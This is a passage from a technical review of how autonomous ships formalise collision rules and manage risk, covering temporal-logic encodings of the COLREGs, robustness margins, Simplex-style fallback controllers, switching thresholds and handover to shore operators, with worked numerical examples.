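The best-known rules at sea are the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) of 1972. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues, 2021) sets out the rules that matter most for collision avoidance. When two power-driven vessels are crossing and risk a collision, the vessel with the other on its starboard side must keep out of the way. It must act early and substantially, and avoid crossing ahead of the other vessel if circumstances allow.

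To apply this, a computer first has to recognise a crossing. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Staying on Spec*, use three tests:

- **Position.** The other vessel is between 10° and 112.5° to starboard of the bow.
- **Heading.** It is heading between 10° and 170° to port of the ship's own heading, so it is moving from right to left.
- **Risk of collision.** The two vessels could meet within a set time.

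A common way to carry out the third test is to calculate when the vessels will be closest and how far apart they will then be. If *p* is the other vessel's position relative to the ship and *v* its relative velocity, and both hold their course and speed, the time and distance at closest approach are

t\* = −(p · v) / (v · v)

d\* = |p + t\* v|

Suppose the ship is heading north at 6 m/s. Another vessel is 2,100 m to the east and 1,800 m to the north, heading west at 6 m/s. It bears 49° to starboard and its heading is 90° to port of the ship's own, so it passes the first two tests. Relative to the ship, it moves 6 m/s west and 6 m/s south. The two will therefore be closest in 23,400 / 72 = 325 seconds, when they are 212 m apart. If the designer requires a separation of 500 m and looks 420 seconds ahead, this is a crossing with a risk of collision, and the ship must give way.

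Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, express the duty in temporal logic. With their time limits filled in and the names shortened, the formula is

G ( persistent crossing ⇒ ( F[0, 130 s] turn ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] no collision course ) )

G means "always", F means "at some time within the interval", ⇒ means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". A crossing is persistent if it is just beginning and would last at least 60 seconds with both vessels on a steady course. When a crossing is persistent, the ship must turn at least 20° to starboard within 130 seconds. It must also be off a collision course at some time between 60 and 200 seconds.

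A turn can satisfy the first half of the requirement but not the second. If the ship holds its course for 60 seconds and then instantly turns 20°, the turn is large enough, but the vessels would pass only 182 m apart. With a 40° turn, the ship passes behind the other vessel at a distance of 570 m and satisfies the whole formula.

### Which rules apply

A ship that sails from the sea into a canal must follow different traffic rules. In *Integrating rule awareness and semantic reasoning in collision-free vessel path planning*, Kougiatsos, Dhyani and Reppa (2026) describe a system that stores the rules and the features of each waterway in a database before the voyage. During the voyage, a reasoning program uses the ship's position to look up the rules in force, and a second program assigns the ship its role in each encounter. They tested the system in simulated head-on and crossing encounters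 on a voyage between coastal and inland waters.

Their test for a risk of collision compares the distance at closest approach with the sum of half of each vessel's length and a safety distance. For two 100 m vessels and a safety distance of 50 m (an invented figure), the threshold is 150 m. The crossing above, at 212 m, would not count as a risk of collision, so the ship would have no duty to give way. The choice of threshold can therefore matter as much as the wording of the rule.

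### Measuring the margin

If a rule requires ships to pass at least 500 m apart, a ship that passes at 501 m and one that passes at 2 km both satisfy it. Signal temporal logic (STL), a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements, distinguishes the two cases by also giving each formula a number called its robustness. This number is positive when the formula holds and negative when it fails, and its size is the margin.

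The calculation takes a margin for each elementary condition and combines these margins. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" changes the sign. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the period, and "at some time" takes the largest. Comparing angles with distances requires a common unit. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, convert both to seconds by dividing distances by the maximum speed and angles by the maximum turning rate. The result is roughly the shortest time in which the vessels could break the rule.

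With the maximum speed of 15 m/s and turning rate of 0.015 rad/s that Müller and colleagues use, and a simple distance margin in place of their velocity-based one, the crossing example gives:

| Turn to starboard | Closest approach | Margin on the turn | Margin on the distance | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20° | 182 m | 0 s | −21 s | −21 s |
| 40° | 570 m | 23 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| 60° | 941 m | 47 s | 29 s | 29 s |

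A planner can use these numbers to prefer the 60° turn, or to find the smallest turn that leaves a chosen margin. But robustness measures how far the ship is from breaking the rule, not the probability that it will. A five-second margin may be plenty in calm water with good radar but too little in a gale.

Compliance figures can also mislead, because a rule of the form "if there is a crossing, give way" is satisfied whenever there is no crossing. Müller and colleagues trained controllers by reinforcement learning and tested them in 10,000 random two-vessel scenarios. The ordinary controller complied in 95.7% of them, but only 21% involved an encounter that required it to act, and it complied in 78.3% of those. Controllers that had also trained on scenarios designed to make them fail complied in about 90% of such encounters, but they reached their destination in only 44% to 47% of scenarios,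 compared with 75% for the ordinary controller.

### Allowing only permitted actions

Krasowski and Althoff use a checking program to enforce the rules instead of relying on the controller to learn them. Before each decision, the program works out which of 49 possible actions comply, and the controller can choose only from those. For a give-way manoeuvre, the program searches through sequences of 40-second steps that begin with a turn of at least 20°. It accepts a sequence if the ship stays clear of the other vessel throughout and is no longer on a collision course at the end. It assumes that the other vessel holds its course and speed, and adds a safety margin around it.

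In simulations of critical encounters, this controller always complied with the formalised rules and never collided. Controllers without the checking program often broke the rules and collided, even after training. This is strong evidence that the method enforces its rules, but the guarantee assumes that there is only one other vessel, that the sea is open and free of fixed obstacles, and that the ship measures the other vessel's position and speed without error.

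### Adding a probability bound

In Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025), in *pacSTL*, the last assumption about a known future gives way to a set of possible movements. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a kind of statistical guarantee. The method works as follows:

1. Simulate 1,500 movements of the other vessel with random disturbances, and fit a region around its possible states at each half-second for the next 2.5 seconds.
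2. Simulate another 1,500 movements and count how many leave these regions. This gives an upper bound on the share of future movements that will do so.
3. For each elementary condition, find the lowest and highest margin anywhere in the region.
4. Combine these with the usual rules of STL to get a lowest and a highest robustness for the whole formula.

The formula holds if both values are positive and fails if both are negative. If their signs differ, the result is undefined. For the simulated vessel, the bound was 4.12%, with a one in a billion chance that an unrepresentative test sample made the bound wrong.

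Krasowski and colleagues applied the method to a head-on encounter. Their formula describes a situation in which the ship must act, so a positive value is a reason to turn. A cautious ship turns as soon as the highest value is positive, while a less cautious one waits until the lowest value is positive too. In the simulation, the cautious ship turned earlier and finished in 142 time steps, while the other took 147. The cautious version also fits the COLREGs well, since they require a vessel that is unsure whether it is meeting another head-on to assume that it is.

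The 4.12% is an upper bound on how often the other vessel's movement falls outside the predicted regions, not a probability of collision, and most such movements would be harmless. It is still a weak guarantee compared with the coastal vessel's limit of 10 in 100,000. With 1,500 test movements and the same confidence, the bound could not fall below about 1.4% even if every movement stayed inside the regions. Reaching 10 in 100,000 would take about 207,000 test movements, all inside the regions. A computer can simulate that many, but the result would depend on the simulator's accuracy.

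Dietrich and colleagues took the method to a laboratory pool, with a 1 m model tug as the autonomous vessel and a 2.6 m model drillship as the other. They measured disturbances in about 100 trial runs, so that the simulator would match the real pool, and tested with and without waves. They compared pacSTL with ordinary STL, which used a single predicted path, and with a monitor based on the time to closest approach. Converted from rates into counts, the results were:

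| Monitor | Encounters | Missed encounters | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary STL | 40 | 5 | 5 |
| pacSTL | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The advantage over ordinary STL is probably real. If the two were equally safe and the encounters independent, all five collisions would occur with the ordinary version only about 3% of the time. The comparison with time to closest approach is much less clear, because one collision in 40 encounters could easily be due to chance. In crossings, both methods detected every encounter and avoided every collision. The published results do not include a rate of unnecessary turns, though a monitor that acts on the worst predicted movement is likely to cause them.

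One setting in the formula is the time within which the vessels could meet. In simulation, raising it from 10 to 20 seconds made the ship turn after an average of 4.0 seconds instead of 6.8. Dietrich and colleagues note that the ship can change this setting during a mission without extra computation. A risk model could therefore make the rule stricter in bad weather, although their experiments did not include a risk model.

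### Safe distances from bounded behaviour

Rules for cars show how far a designer can go without probabilities. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for when a self-driving car is in a dangerous situation and what it must then do. RSS assumes that other road users stay within stated limits, such as a maximum braking rate. For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

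d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

or zero if this is negative. Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the front car suddenly brakes at the maximum rate *b_max*. During the response time, the rear car is still accelerating at its maximum rate *a*, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least *b_min*.

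Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, and *a*, *b_min* and *b_max* are 2, 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car travels 21 m before it brakes and 60.5 m while braking. The front car stops in 25 m, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. As long as the assumptions hold, a rear car that keeps this distance and responds properly will not hit the front car, regardless of how likely hard braking is.

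The emergency rule of Krasowski and Althoff uses the same idea at sea. It calculates everywhere the other vessel could be over the next 180 seconds, assuming that vessel never exceeds 10 m/s or accelerates at more than 0.045 m/s². If the ship's course would take it somewhere the other vessel could be at the same time, the ship must make an emergency manoeuvre.

The safety and practicality of such rules depend on the limits they assume. If a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 77 m, and a car that keeps 56.5 m may crash while following its rule. Choosing limits that are almost never exceeded makes the system very cautious. Under the emergency rule's limits, a vessel moving at 5 m/s could be up to 729 m to either side of its expected position after 180 seconds. A ship that avoided the whole area would have trouble passing other vessels in a narrow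 channel.

Under RSS, designers still have to judge how likely extreme behaviour is, but they do so in advance, when they choose the limits. A live risk estimate could adjust those limits during driving, for instance by lowering the assumed braking rate when the road is wet.

### Phrases without numbers

The COLREGs refer to "good seamanship" and the "ordinary practice of seamen", which have no measurable definition. They also require a safe speed, and changes of course large enough for the other vessel to notice. Larsen and colleagues found the rules on safe speed and on action to avoid collision particularly hard to quantify and concentrated on the rules for head-on and crossing encounters. They trained their controller using a measure of collision risk as a stand-in for the rules, rather than translating each phrase. The rules exist to reduce that risk, so the two often agree, but they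 can conflict. The COLREGs require sharp turns to make a vessel's intentions clear, even where a gentler turn would use less energy or carry less collision risk.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) separates the logical form of a road traffic rule from the concrete meaning of its terms. This helps with some of the vagueness. If mariners dispute whether 20° is a large enough turn, engineers can change the number without rewriting the formula. But they still have to agree on a number, and researchers often choose different ones. Dietrich and colleagues use a head-on sector of 10° on either side of the bow, while Krasowski and Althoff set their head-on tolerance at 5°. An encounter near the boundary could count as head-on in one system and not in the other, so two ships with different systems might expect different manoeuvres from each other.

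Good seamanship is harder to express as a formal rule because it includes precautions that nobody thought to list, and choosing the rule's numbers carefully does not add them.

### When following the rules is not enough

The COLREGs define encounters between two vessels. When three vessels meet, one may have to hold its course for the second and turn for the third. Krasowski and Althoff point out that the COLREGs do not specify how to resolve such conflicts, so they restrict their method to two vessels. A designer can rank the conflicting rules, but the other ships will not know the ranking. Müller and colleagues argue that regulators and researchers need rules that vessels can always satisfy, though proving that vessels can always satisfy a set of rules is difficult even for simplified ship movements.

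A manoeuvre that complies with the COLREGs can still be dangerous. If another vessel fails to give way, a ship that holds its course may collide with it. Krasowski and Althoff therefore rank their emergency rule above all the others. It requires a manoeuvre that minimises the risk of collision. Because the COLREGs do not define what that means, Krasowski and Althoff could not verify that their manoeuvres achieve it, so they wrote separate manoeuvres for three kinds of emergency. A risk model could help here by comparing the manoeuvres that remain when the ordinary rules have failed.

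### Likelihood and consequence

Gezer and colleagues argue that barrier functions, model predictive control and signal temporal logic all ignore likelihood and consequence. This is too broad a claim about predictive control, since the controller of Tengesdal and colleagues scores each manoeuvre for its probability of collision. The claim holds for ordinary temporal logic, in which passing 499 m from a buoy or from a gas carrier is the same breach of a 500 m clearance rule.

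Probabilistic versions address the objection's point about likelihood. Besides pacSTL, Krasowski and colleagues describe earlier languages in which each elementary condition must hold with a probability the user chooses, which amounts to putting chance constraints inside a formula. These languages need a probability model for every condition, which engineers must revise when the conditions change. Gezer and Skjetne, who helped raise the objection, also worked on both pacSTL papers, so they evidently see the approaches as complementary.

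None of these versions measures consequences. A designer can account for them by hand, with a greater clearance or a higher required probability for more serious hazards. Alternatively, a live risk model can set the clearance, for example 500 m for most vessels and 900 m for a gas carrier in strong wind. An error in the model could then make the clearance too small when it matters most. To prevent this, the designer can let the model raise the clearance but never lower it below the value from the pre-voyage analysis, in this example 500 m. The ship would then sometimes give harmless objects more room than they need.

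## Risk as a trigger for changing mode or handing over control

Designers can use a risk model to decide which planner, mode or person is in charge, rather than to change the ship's plan by adding a cost term or raising a clearance. While the estimated risk is low, a coastal vessel follows its normal plan, unaffected by the risk model. When the estimate gets too high, the vessel slows down, switches to a simpler controller or calls its supervisor ashore.

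This arrangement suits planners that nobody can fully check. Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, point out that engineers cannot get strong evidence that a machine-learning component will always work as intended. They would therefore make a separate channel responsible for safety. The risk model also only has to compare a few modes instead of thousands of possible paths.

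### The Simplex architecture

The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which control engineers developed in the 1990s. It has four parts:

1. An advanced controller runs the vehicle most of the time. It can be as complex as its designers like, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
2. A fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify in advance.
3. A monitor checks the vehicle's state and the advanced controller's next command.
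4. A switching condition determines when the fallback takes over and when the advanced controller gets control back.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the fallback does not have to do the same job as the advanced controller. A fallback that can only stop the ship is good enough wherever stopping is safe.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the term run-time assurance for Simplex and related designs that override unsafe commands during operation. In its opening example, the unverified controller is a human. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less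 than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The main advantage is that the safety proof does not get harder as the advanced controller gets more complex. Designers can also replace that controller without repeating the proof. The standards body ASTM International has turned the approach into an aviation standard, F3269, which describes placing a safety monitor and recovery functions around a function too complex for ordinary verification. The first version, from 2017, covered unmanned aircraft, and a 2021 revision extended it to other aircraft.

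The guarantee depends on the monitor and the fallback running in every control cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) gives the example of an operating-system fault that crashes one of them and leaves the vehicle unprotected. A ship that runs its planner, monitor and fallback on one computer could lose all three at once.

### Switching while the fallback can still work

A ship that has not yet hit anything may already be unable to avoid a collision. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that satisfy the safety constraint now from the smaller set in which the vehicle can keep satisfying it. For a ship approaching a shoal, the smaller set contains the states in which it can still stop in time. With the deceleration of 0.05 m/s² from the earlier fog example, a ship at 6 m/s needs 360 m to stop. If it is 250 m from the shoal, it will run aground even though it is still in deep water.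 A monitor that waits for the distance to become dangerously small would switch to the fallback too late to prevent the grounding.

The switch also has to come slightly before this boundary. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the furthest the vehicle could move between two checks. If the monitor checks every 10 seconds, a ship at 6 m/s can travel 60 m between checks, so the fallback must take over at least 420 m from the shoal. Slow engines or an error in the measured position would add to this distance.

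Engineers can calculate the recoverable states before the voyage, or the monitor can test during the voyage whether the ship's present state is recoverable. To test it, the monitor simulates the fallback from that state and checks that it would reach a safe end state without breaking a constraint. Hobbs and colleagues note that testing during the voyage works better for complex vehicles and changing surroundings, but the simulation may become less accurate the further ahead it goes.

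Run-time checks can replace advance verification of the fallback. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved such a design safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft. The neural networks controlling the aircraft occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented collisions. A ship could then use a fallback that plans a route to an anchorage, which is more useful than stopping but much harder to verify in advance.

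These switching conditions test whether the fallback can still succeed, given a model of the ship and assumptions about its surroundings, so none of them needs a probability. A risk estimate can trigger milder changes earlier, such as a lower speed, with the recoverability test kept as the final safeguard. This division also limits the damage from poor estimates, which matters if, as Hoem (2022) argues in *Risk assessment in the design phase of maritime autonomous ships*, accurate quantitative estimates are not feasible for autonomous ships.

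### Two thresholds

Suppose the coastal vessel has left on route B, with a risk of 8 in 100,000. Visibility falls, and the estimate rises to 15. The vessel slows down when the estimate reaches 10 and resumes normal speed only when it falls below 6. The estimate is for a whole transit in the present conditions. As in the earlier rule about late detection, it is always calculated for normal speed, so slowing down does not lower it.

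The table compares this rule with a single threshold of 10, using invented estimates from successive minutes.

| Minute | Estimate | Single threshold of 10 | Slow at 10, resume below 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Normal | Normal |
| 1 | 15 | Slow | Slow |
| 2 | 11 | Slow | Slow |
| 3 | 9 | Normal | Slow |
| 4 | 12 | Slow | Slow |
| 5 | 9 | Normal | Slow |
| 6 | 11 | Slow | Slow |
| 7 | 7 | Normal | Slow |
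| 8 | 5 | Normal | Normal |

The vessel changes speed six times in eight minutes with the single threshold and twice with two thresholds. Control engineers call the rapid switching "chattering" and the gap between the thresholds "hysteresis".

The gap prevents frequent switching because small errors rarely cross it. Suppose the true risk stays at 10, and each minute's estimate has an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1. Under the single threshold, half of the estimates fall on each side, so the vessel changes speed about 30 times an hour. Under the double threshold, a slow vessel resumes only if the error is below −4, which happens about once every 22 days.

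But with a lower threshold of 6, the vessel would stay slow on this route even after the fog lifts, because the estimate would only return to 8, its value in good visibility at departure. Raising the lower threshold to 9 solves this, but each estimate then has a 16% chance of falling below it by mistake when the true risk is 10. If the vessel waits for five estimates in a row below 9, the chance that any given five are all mistaken falls to about 1 in 10,000, assuming independent errors. Real errors often persist from one minute to the next, so the actual protection would be weaker.

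Another remedy is a minimum time in each mode. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor waits for the vehicle to become stable under the fallback before it returns control. The wait is based on average dwell time, which permits an occasional quick switch as long as the average interval between switches is long enough. Such a delay should apply only to the return, because the switch to the fallback has to happen as soon as it is necessary.

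### Switching controllers at sea

Dynamic positioning systems, which use thrusters to hold a vessel in place without anchors, switched between controllers before risk models came into use. *Increasing the Operation Window of Dynamic Positioned Vessels* (2014) describes a hybrid controller for changing sea states, made up of a set of controllers and the logic that selects among them. In simulated extreme seas, the hybrid controller performed well while a single controller became unstable. *Hybrid controller concept for dynamic positioning of marine vessels with experimental results* tested a related design in model-scale experiments and on data from a full-scale vessel.

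In a supply-vessel case study, Thieme and colleagues add a risk model to such a controller and show how the switching logic can use the model's output. A risk model improves on sea state alone as a trigger because it can combine the waves with other conditions. For example, in 3 m waves, a vessel with all its thrusters working 500 m from a platform may be able to keep its normal controller, while a vessel with a failed thruster 50 m away should probably have started to withdraw. Because the case study is a demonstration, the evidence that switching improves control comes mainly from the hybrid-control studies.

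Singh, Ahmadi Dastgerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Safe Finite-Time Guidance for Marine Vehicles*, use a risk index to switch a vessel between following waypoints and avoiding obstacles. The index is

RI = ⅓ [ F(distance at closest approach) + F(time to closest approach) + F(present distance) ]

Each *F* is a fuzzy membership function, a smooth curve that falls from 1 at low values to 0 at high ones. Each quantity has its own settings for the curve. The vessel starts to avoid an obstacle when the obstacle's safety zone lies across the vessel's path and the index reaches a threshold *K*.

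Suppose the vessel is heading straight for a fixed obstacle at 12 m/s. The distance at closest approach is zero, so the first term is 1. With invented settings, the other two terms fall from 1 at 60 m (5 seconds away) to 0 at 300 m (25 seconds away). The vessel starts its manoeuvre 273 m from the obstacle if *K* is 0.35, and 215 m from it if *K* is 0.5. Under the simple distance rule in the researchers' example, a vessel at the same speed would not start until 62 m. Starting early allows a gentler turn, which saves energy and is more comfortable for passengers.

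Because of the averaging, the first term alone contributes one third when an obstacle is dead ahead, so with any *K* below one third the vessel would begin avoiding the obstacle from any distance. In the researchers' simulation, the vessel kept the required 50 m from the obstacle with both values of *K* and returned to its waypoint once the straight path was clear. The return depended on the path, not the index, so small changes in the index could not make the vessel switch back and forth between avoiding the obstacle and heading for the waypoint. The method's mathematical guarantee covers only a single obstacle that stays still or holds its course and speed.

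A ship with several failures at once may need a decision model that, unlike a threshold, can account for the likely results of each control strategy before the ship switches. *Safe Navigation of Autonomous Vessels in Inland Waterways* (Dhyani, 2026) builds a Bayesian network from a hazard analysis and uses it to estimate how likely the vessel is to move from one state to another. A decision model for situations that the vessel can only partly observe then selects the control strategy. In a case study of a complex failure on an inland waterway, the method selected strategies reliably.

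### Road vehicles and farm machinery

Schneider and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany separate monitoring how dangerous the situation is from monitoring what the system can still do safely.

Their Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment (SINADRA) addresses the first for automated vehicles. Simple measures such as time to collision are the same whether the road is dry or icy. SINADRA uses a Bayesian network to account for road layout, lighting, weather, traffic rules and interactions between road users. It classifies the risk of particular unsafe behaviours in the current situation, and the vehicle can adjust its settings to match that risk. *LADRI* (2024) describes a related method that predicts risk with machine learning instead of a Bayesian network.

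The second question is the subject of conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. An ordinary certificate assumes fixed conditions. A ConSert contains several guarantees, each of which holds only if stated demands are met, and the system checks the demands during operation. Experts approve the whole set in advance. A ConSert for the coastal vessel might look like this:

| Demands | Guarantee |
|---|---|
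| Radar works and position error is below 5 m | Safe at up to 12 knots |
| Radar works and position error is below 20 m | Safe at up to 6 knots |
| Neither | No guarantee under way, so use the fallback |

If a satellite receiver degrades and the position error grows from 3 m to 12 m, the vessel loses the first guarantee and slows to 6 knots. A vessel designed for only one set of conditions might have to stop instead.

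ConSerts can also connect machines from different manufacturers. In Schneider and colleagues' example, a baler controls the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it. The baler's manufacturer cannot know in advance which tractor a farmer will use. The tractor therefore reports its guarantees, and the baler uses these to determine its own guarantees and set a maximum speed.

Engineers can develop ConSerts with ordinary safety methods because their logic consists of yes-or-no conditions. Schneider and colleagues are less confident about risk assessment, which may depend on machine learning. They suggest using risk assessment as an outer layer that keeps the system out of dangerous situations, with a conventional safety mechanism underneath. A ConSert can still be wrong if its demands omit something important, such as ice on the radar antenna.

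### The operational envelope and the minimum risk condition

An operational envelope is the range of conditions in which designers have shown that the system can operate, such as wind below 15 m/s, visibility above 500 m and a working link to shore. Road-vehicle engineers call it the operational design domain. The system should change mode as it approaches the edge of the envelope, even when the risk estimate is low, because a risk model made for those conditions may be wrong outside them.

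The minimum risk condition is the state the system should reach when it cannot or should not continue. For a car, this is usually a stop, preferably away from traffic. Hobbs and colleagues note that not every vehicle can stop. A fixed-wing aircraft can instead fly in a circle known to be safe, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit.

A ship can stop its engines, but wind and current will still move it. If it drifts at 0.5 m/s towards a shoal 600 m away, it runs aground in 20 minutes. Its rudder has little effect at low speed, so it may also be unable to turn away from other traffic. Anchoring requires a suitable depth and seabed, with no cables or pipelines below. In a narrow channel, a stopped ship may block other ships, so continuing slowly to a waiting area may be safer.

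Offshore work adds another delay, because a vessel connected to a well or supporting divers cannot leave immediately. DNV GL's *Safe termination of DP operations using battery hybrid DP systems* is about the time a vessel needs to end such an operation safely. If a failure leaves the vessel with 30 minutes of battery power and ending the operation takes 25, the crew or the control system has five minutes to decide.

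The minimum risk condition therefore has to change with the ship's position, equipment and task. It may also depend on things that charts do not show, such as smoke on a quay or swimmers at an anchorage. A vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, might recognise them. By the logic of Simplex, the model should choose only from manoeuvres that a simpler program has already checked for grounding and collision. If the model does not choose in time, the ship should use a default manoeuvre that the program has also checked.

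### False alarms and late warnings

Dangerous situations are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one hour in 1,000 is dangerous, and the monitor detects 99% of dangerous hours but raises an alarm in 1% of safe ones. In 1,000 hours it gives about one true alarm and ten false ones. A supervisor who has just dealt with ten false alarms may react slowly to the next alarm.

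Better estimates reduce false alarms. For sensor faults, Dhyani uses thresholds that adapt to disturbances and modelling errors, so that these do not trigger an alarm. Schneider and colleagues mention combining uncertainty estimates from several moments, because single estimates are high often enough to trigger too many responses. Designers can also set a low threshold for minor, reversible responses and a higher one for drastic ones, since slowing down for ten false alarms may add half an hour in total, while ten emergency stops could cause an accident.

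Raising every threshold to avoid false alarms would delay real warnings, and the choice of statistic can delay them too. *Operational criteria for DP operated facilities*, from the Norwegian offshore safety regulator Havtil, criticises the industry's use of the "most probable maximum", the most likely value of the largest movement in a period, to set limits for dynamic positioning. The actual largest movement exceeds this value in 63% of cases, and exceeds the average maximum in 43%. A crew that continues until the most probable maximum reaches the safe boundary should expect to cross that boundary more often than not. Havtil has examined the probability of success as an alternative criterion, which makes the chance of failure explicit.

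### When the switch itself is dangerous

Before switching modes, the monitor should estimate the risk of the new mode, including the transition, because a high estimate for the present mode does not prove that another mode is safer. Suppose a ship is crossing ahead of a ferry at 6 m/s and has 300 m to go before it is clear of the ferry's path. It will be clear in 50 seconds, and the ferry arrives in 90. If the ship slows to 3 m/s now because of fog, it will need 100 seconds and will still be in the ferry's path when the ferry arrives. The ship should therefore hold its speed for 50 seconds and then slow down.

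Switching too quickly between two controllers can make the system unstable even if each controller is stable on its own, which is another reason for a minimum dwell time. The fallback also has to start from whatever state the advanced controller left the ship in. If the ship is halfway through a hard turn, a fallback that assumes a steady course may begin with the wrong rudder command. Engineers therefore have to verify the fallback from every state in which it might take over.

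A shield avoids a full switch by leaving the advanced controller in charge and rejecting or changing only its unsafe commands, as the barrier functions described earlier do. This is less disruptive, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that such filters can chatter too, and it prefers Simplex for real-time systems with limited computing power.

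### Handing over to an operator ashore

Calling a human supervisor for help is an attractive last step because the supervisor may understand a situation that the designers never considered, but it is also the least predictable step. *Human‑centred risk assessment for a land‑based control interface for an autonomous vessel* (2022) treats the change from autonomous to manual control in critical situations as a major part of the new risks of autonomous ferries.

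Time is the most obvious difficulty. Suppose a ship at 6 m/s detects an obstacle at 600 m. It needs 360 m to stop, so the supervisor has 40 seconds to understand the situation and act before the ship must brake by itself. At 4 m/s the ship needs only 160 m to stop, and the supervisor has 110 seconds. Slowing down before calling the supervisor therefore almost triples the time available. The 40 seconds available at the higher speed falls between the critical windows of 20 and 60 seconds that Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) tested with operators in simulations, in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*.

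Automated cars have the same problem. At level 3 of the usual six-level scale for driving automation, drivers may look away from the road but must take over when the car signals them to. Schneider and colleagues report that critics doubt this is practical, because drivers may need more time to regain awareness than the car's sensors can provide. They consider it cleaner not to involve the driver in driving at all.

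It is harder to restore an operator's awareness of the situation than to get their attention. Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues warn that automation can reduce the awareness of dynamic positioning operators. They also report that a combination of technical and human failures was the main cause of nearly all the accidents in the statistics they cite. An operator who takes over without knowing that a thruster has failed may do worse than the automatic system would have.

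*Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* includes a 2024 study by Johansen and Utne on collaboration between people and a supervisory risk controller. One way to bring people into such a controller is to treat the human as another mode with its own risk. Suppose the coastal vessel in fog has a risk of 15 if it continues alone at normal speed. An operator who takes over successfully lowers this to 4, but one who misreads the situation raises it to 40. If *p* is the probability of a successful takeover, the risk after a handover is

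4p + 40(1 − p)

The handover is safer than continuing only if *p* is above 69%. If the vessel can instead slow down by itself and reduce the risk to 7, *p* must be above 92%. A designer who assumes that the operator always succeeds would choose the handover in both cases.

The vessel also needs a plan for when the operator does not respond. *Online modelling of risk for DP operations* considers a risk model that warns the operator and could lead the system to act if there is no response. The deadline for a response should be the last moment at which the fallback can still succeed, rather than a fixed number of seconds. The ship then starts its fallback at the deadline whether the operator has not responded or the connection has been lost, and it can start earlier if it detects the loss.

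One supervisor may be responsible for several vessels. Suppose ten vessels each call independently about once every 50 hours, and each call takes ten minutes. The chance that another vessel calls during a given call is only about 3%. But calls are not independent when they share a cause. A fog bank could push all ten estimates above 10 within a few minutes, and nine vessels would have to manage without help. A control centre can plan for this by having the vessels slow down automatically in fog and reserving calls for problems specific to one vessel.

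## Whether the methods lead to different decisions

A handover clearly changes what happens on a ship. The effect of choosing a weight, a limit or a priority order is less obvious, because all three methods use the same times and risks to select one option. They can still lead to different decisions. For the coastal vessel, a limit of 10 selects B, but no weight does. Under certain conditions, however, limits and priorities are equivalent to a single cost, and some real decisions meet those conditions.

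### When a weight and a limit agree

Any option chosen with a positive weight can also be chosen with a limit on risk, so half of the claim always holds. Suppose option X has the lowest total t + w · r at some positive weight *w*. No option can be both faster than X and at least as safe, because its total would then be lower. X is therefore the fastest option under a limit equal to its own risk. Hugh Everett published this result in 1963, and it requires no assumptions about the options.

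The other half starts from a limit *R* and looks for a weight that gives the same choice. The usual tool is the Lagrangian,

L = t + w · (r − R)

where *w* is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed *w*, the term w · R is the same for every option, so minimising L is the same as minimising the single cost. A multiplier that matches the limit exists if at least one option is strictly below the limit and the problem is convex. Convexity here means that the ship can blend any two options, and that the blend is no slower and no riskier than the average of the two.

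Suppose a ship can pass a shoal at any distance it likes. If it goes *x* km farther out than the shortest safe-looking route, then

t = 40 + 5x

r = 20 / (1 + x)

With a limit of 5, the ship goes 3 km out and takes 55 minutes. With a weight w on risk, it moves outwards until the time added by another kilometre equals the reduction in weighted risk, which happens when 5 = 20w / (1 + x)². A weight of 4 gives x = 3, which is the same route. The multiplier shows how much time the owner would save by loosening the limit, which is about 4 minutes per unit near a limit of 5. Choosing a limit therefore implicitly sets a trade-off between time and risk.

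### The same ship in other weather

The weight of 4 is only right for one set of conditions. Suppose fog doubles the risk at every distance, very good visibility halves it, and the designer keeps either the limit of 5 or the weight of 4.

| Conditions | Limit of 5: time | Limit of 5: risk | Weight of 4: time | Weight of 4: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very good visibility | 45 min | 5 | 49 min | 3.5 |
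| Normal | 55 min | 5 | 55 min | 5 |
| Fog | 75 min | 5 | 63 min | 7.1 |

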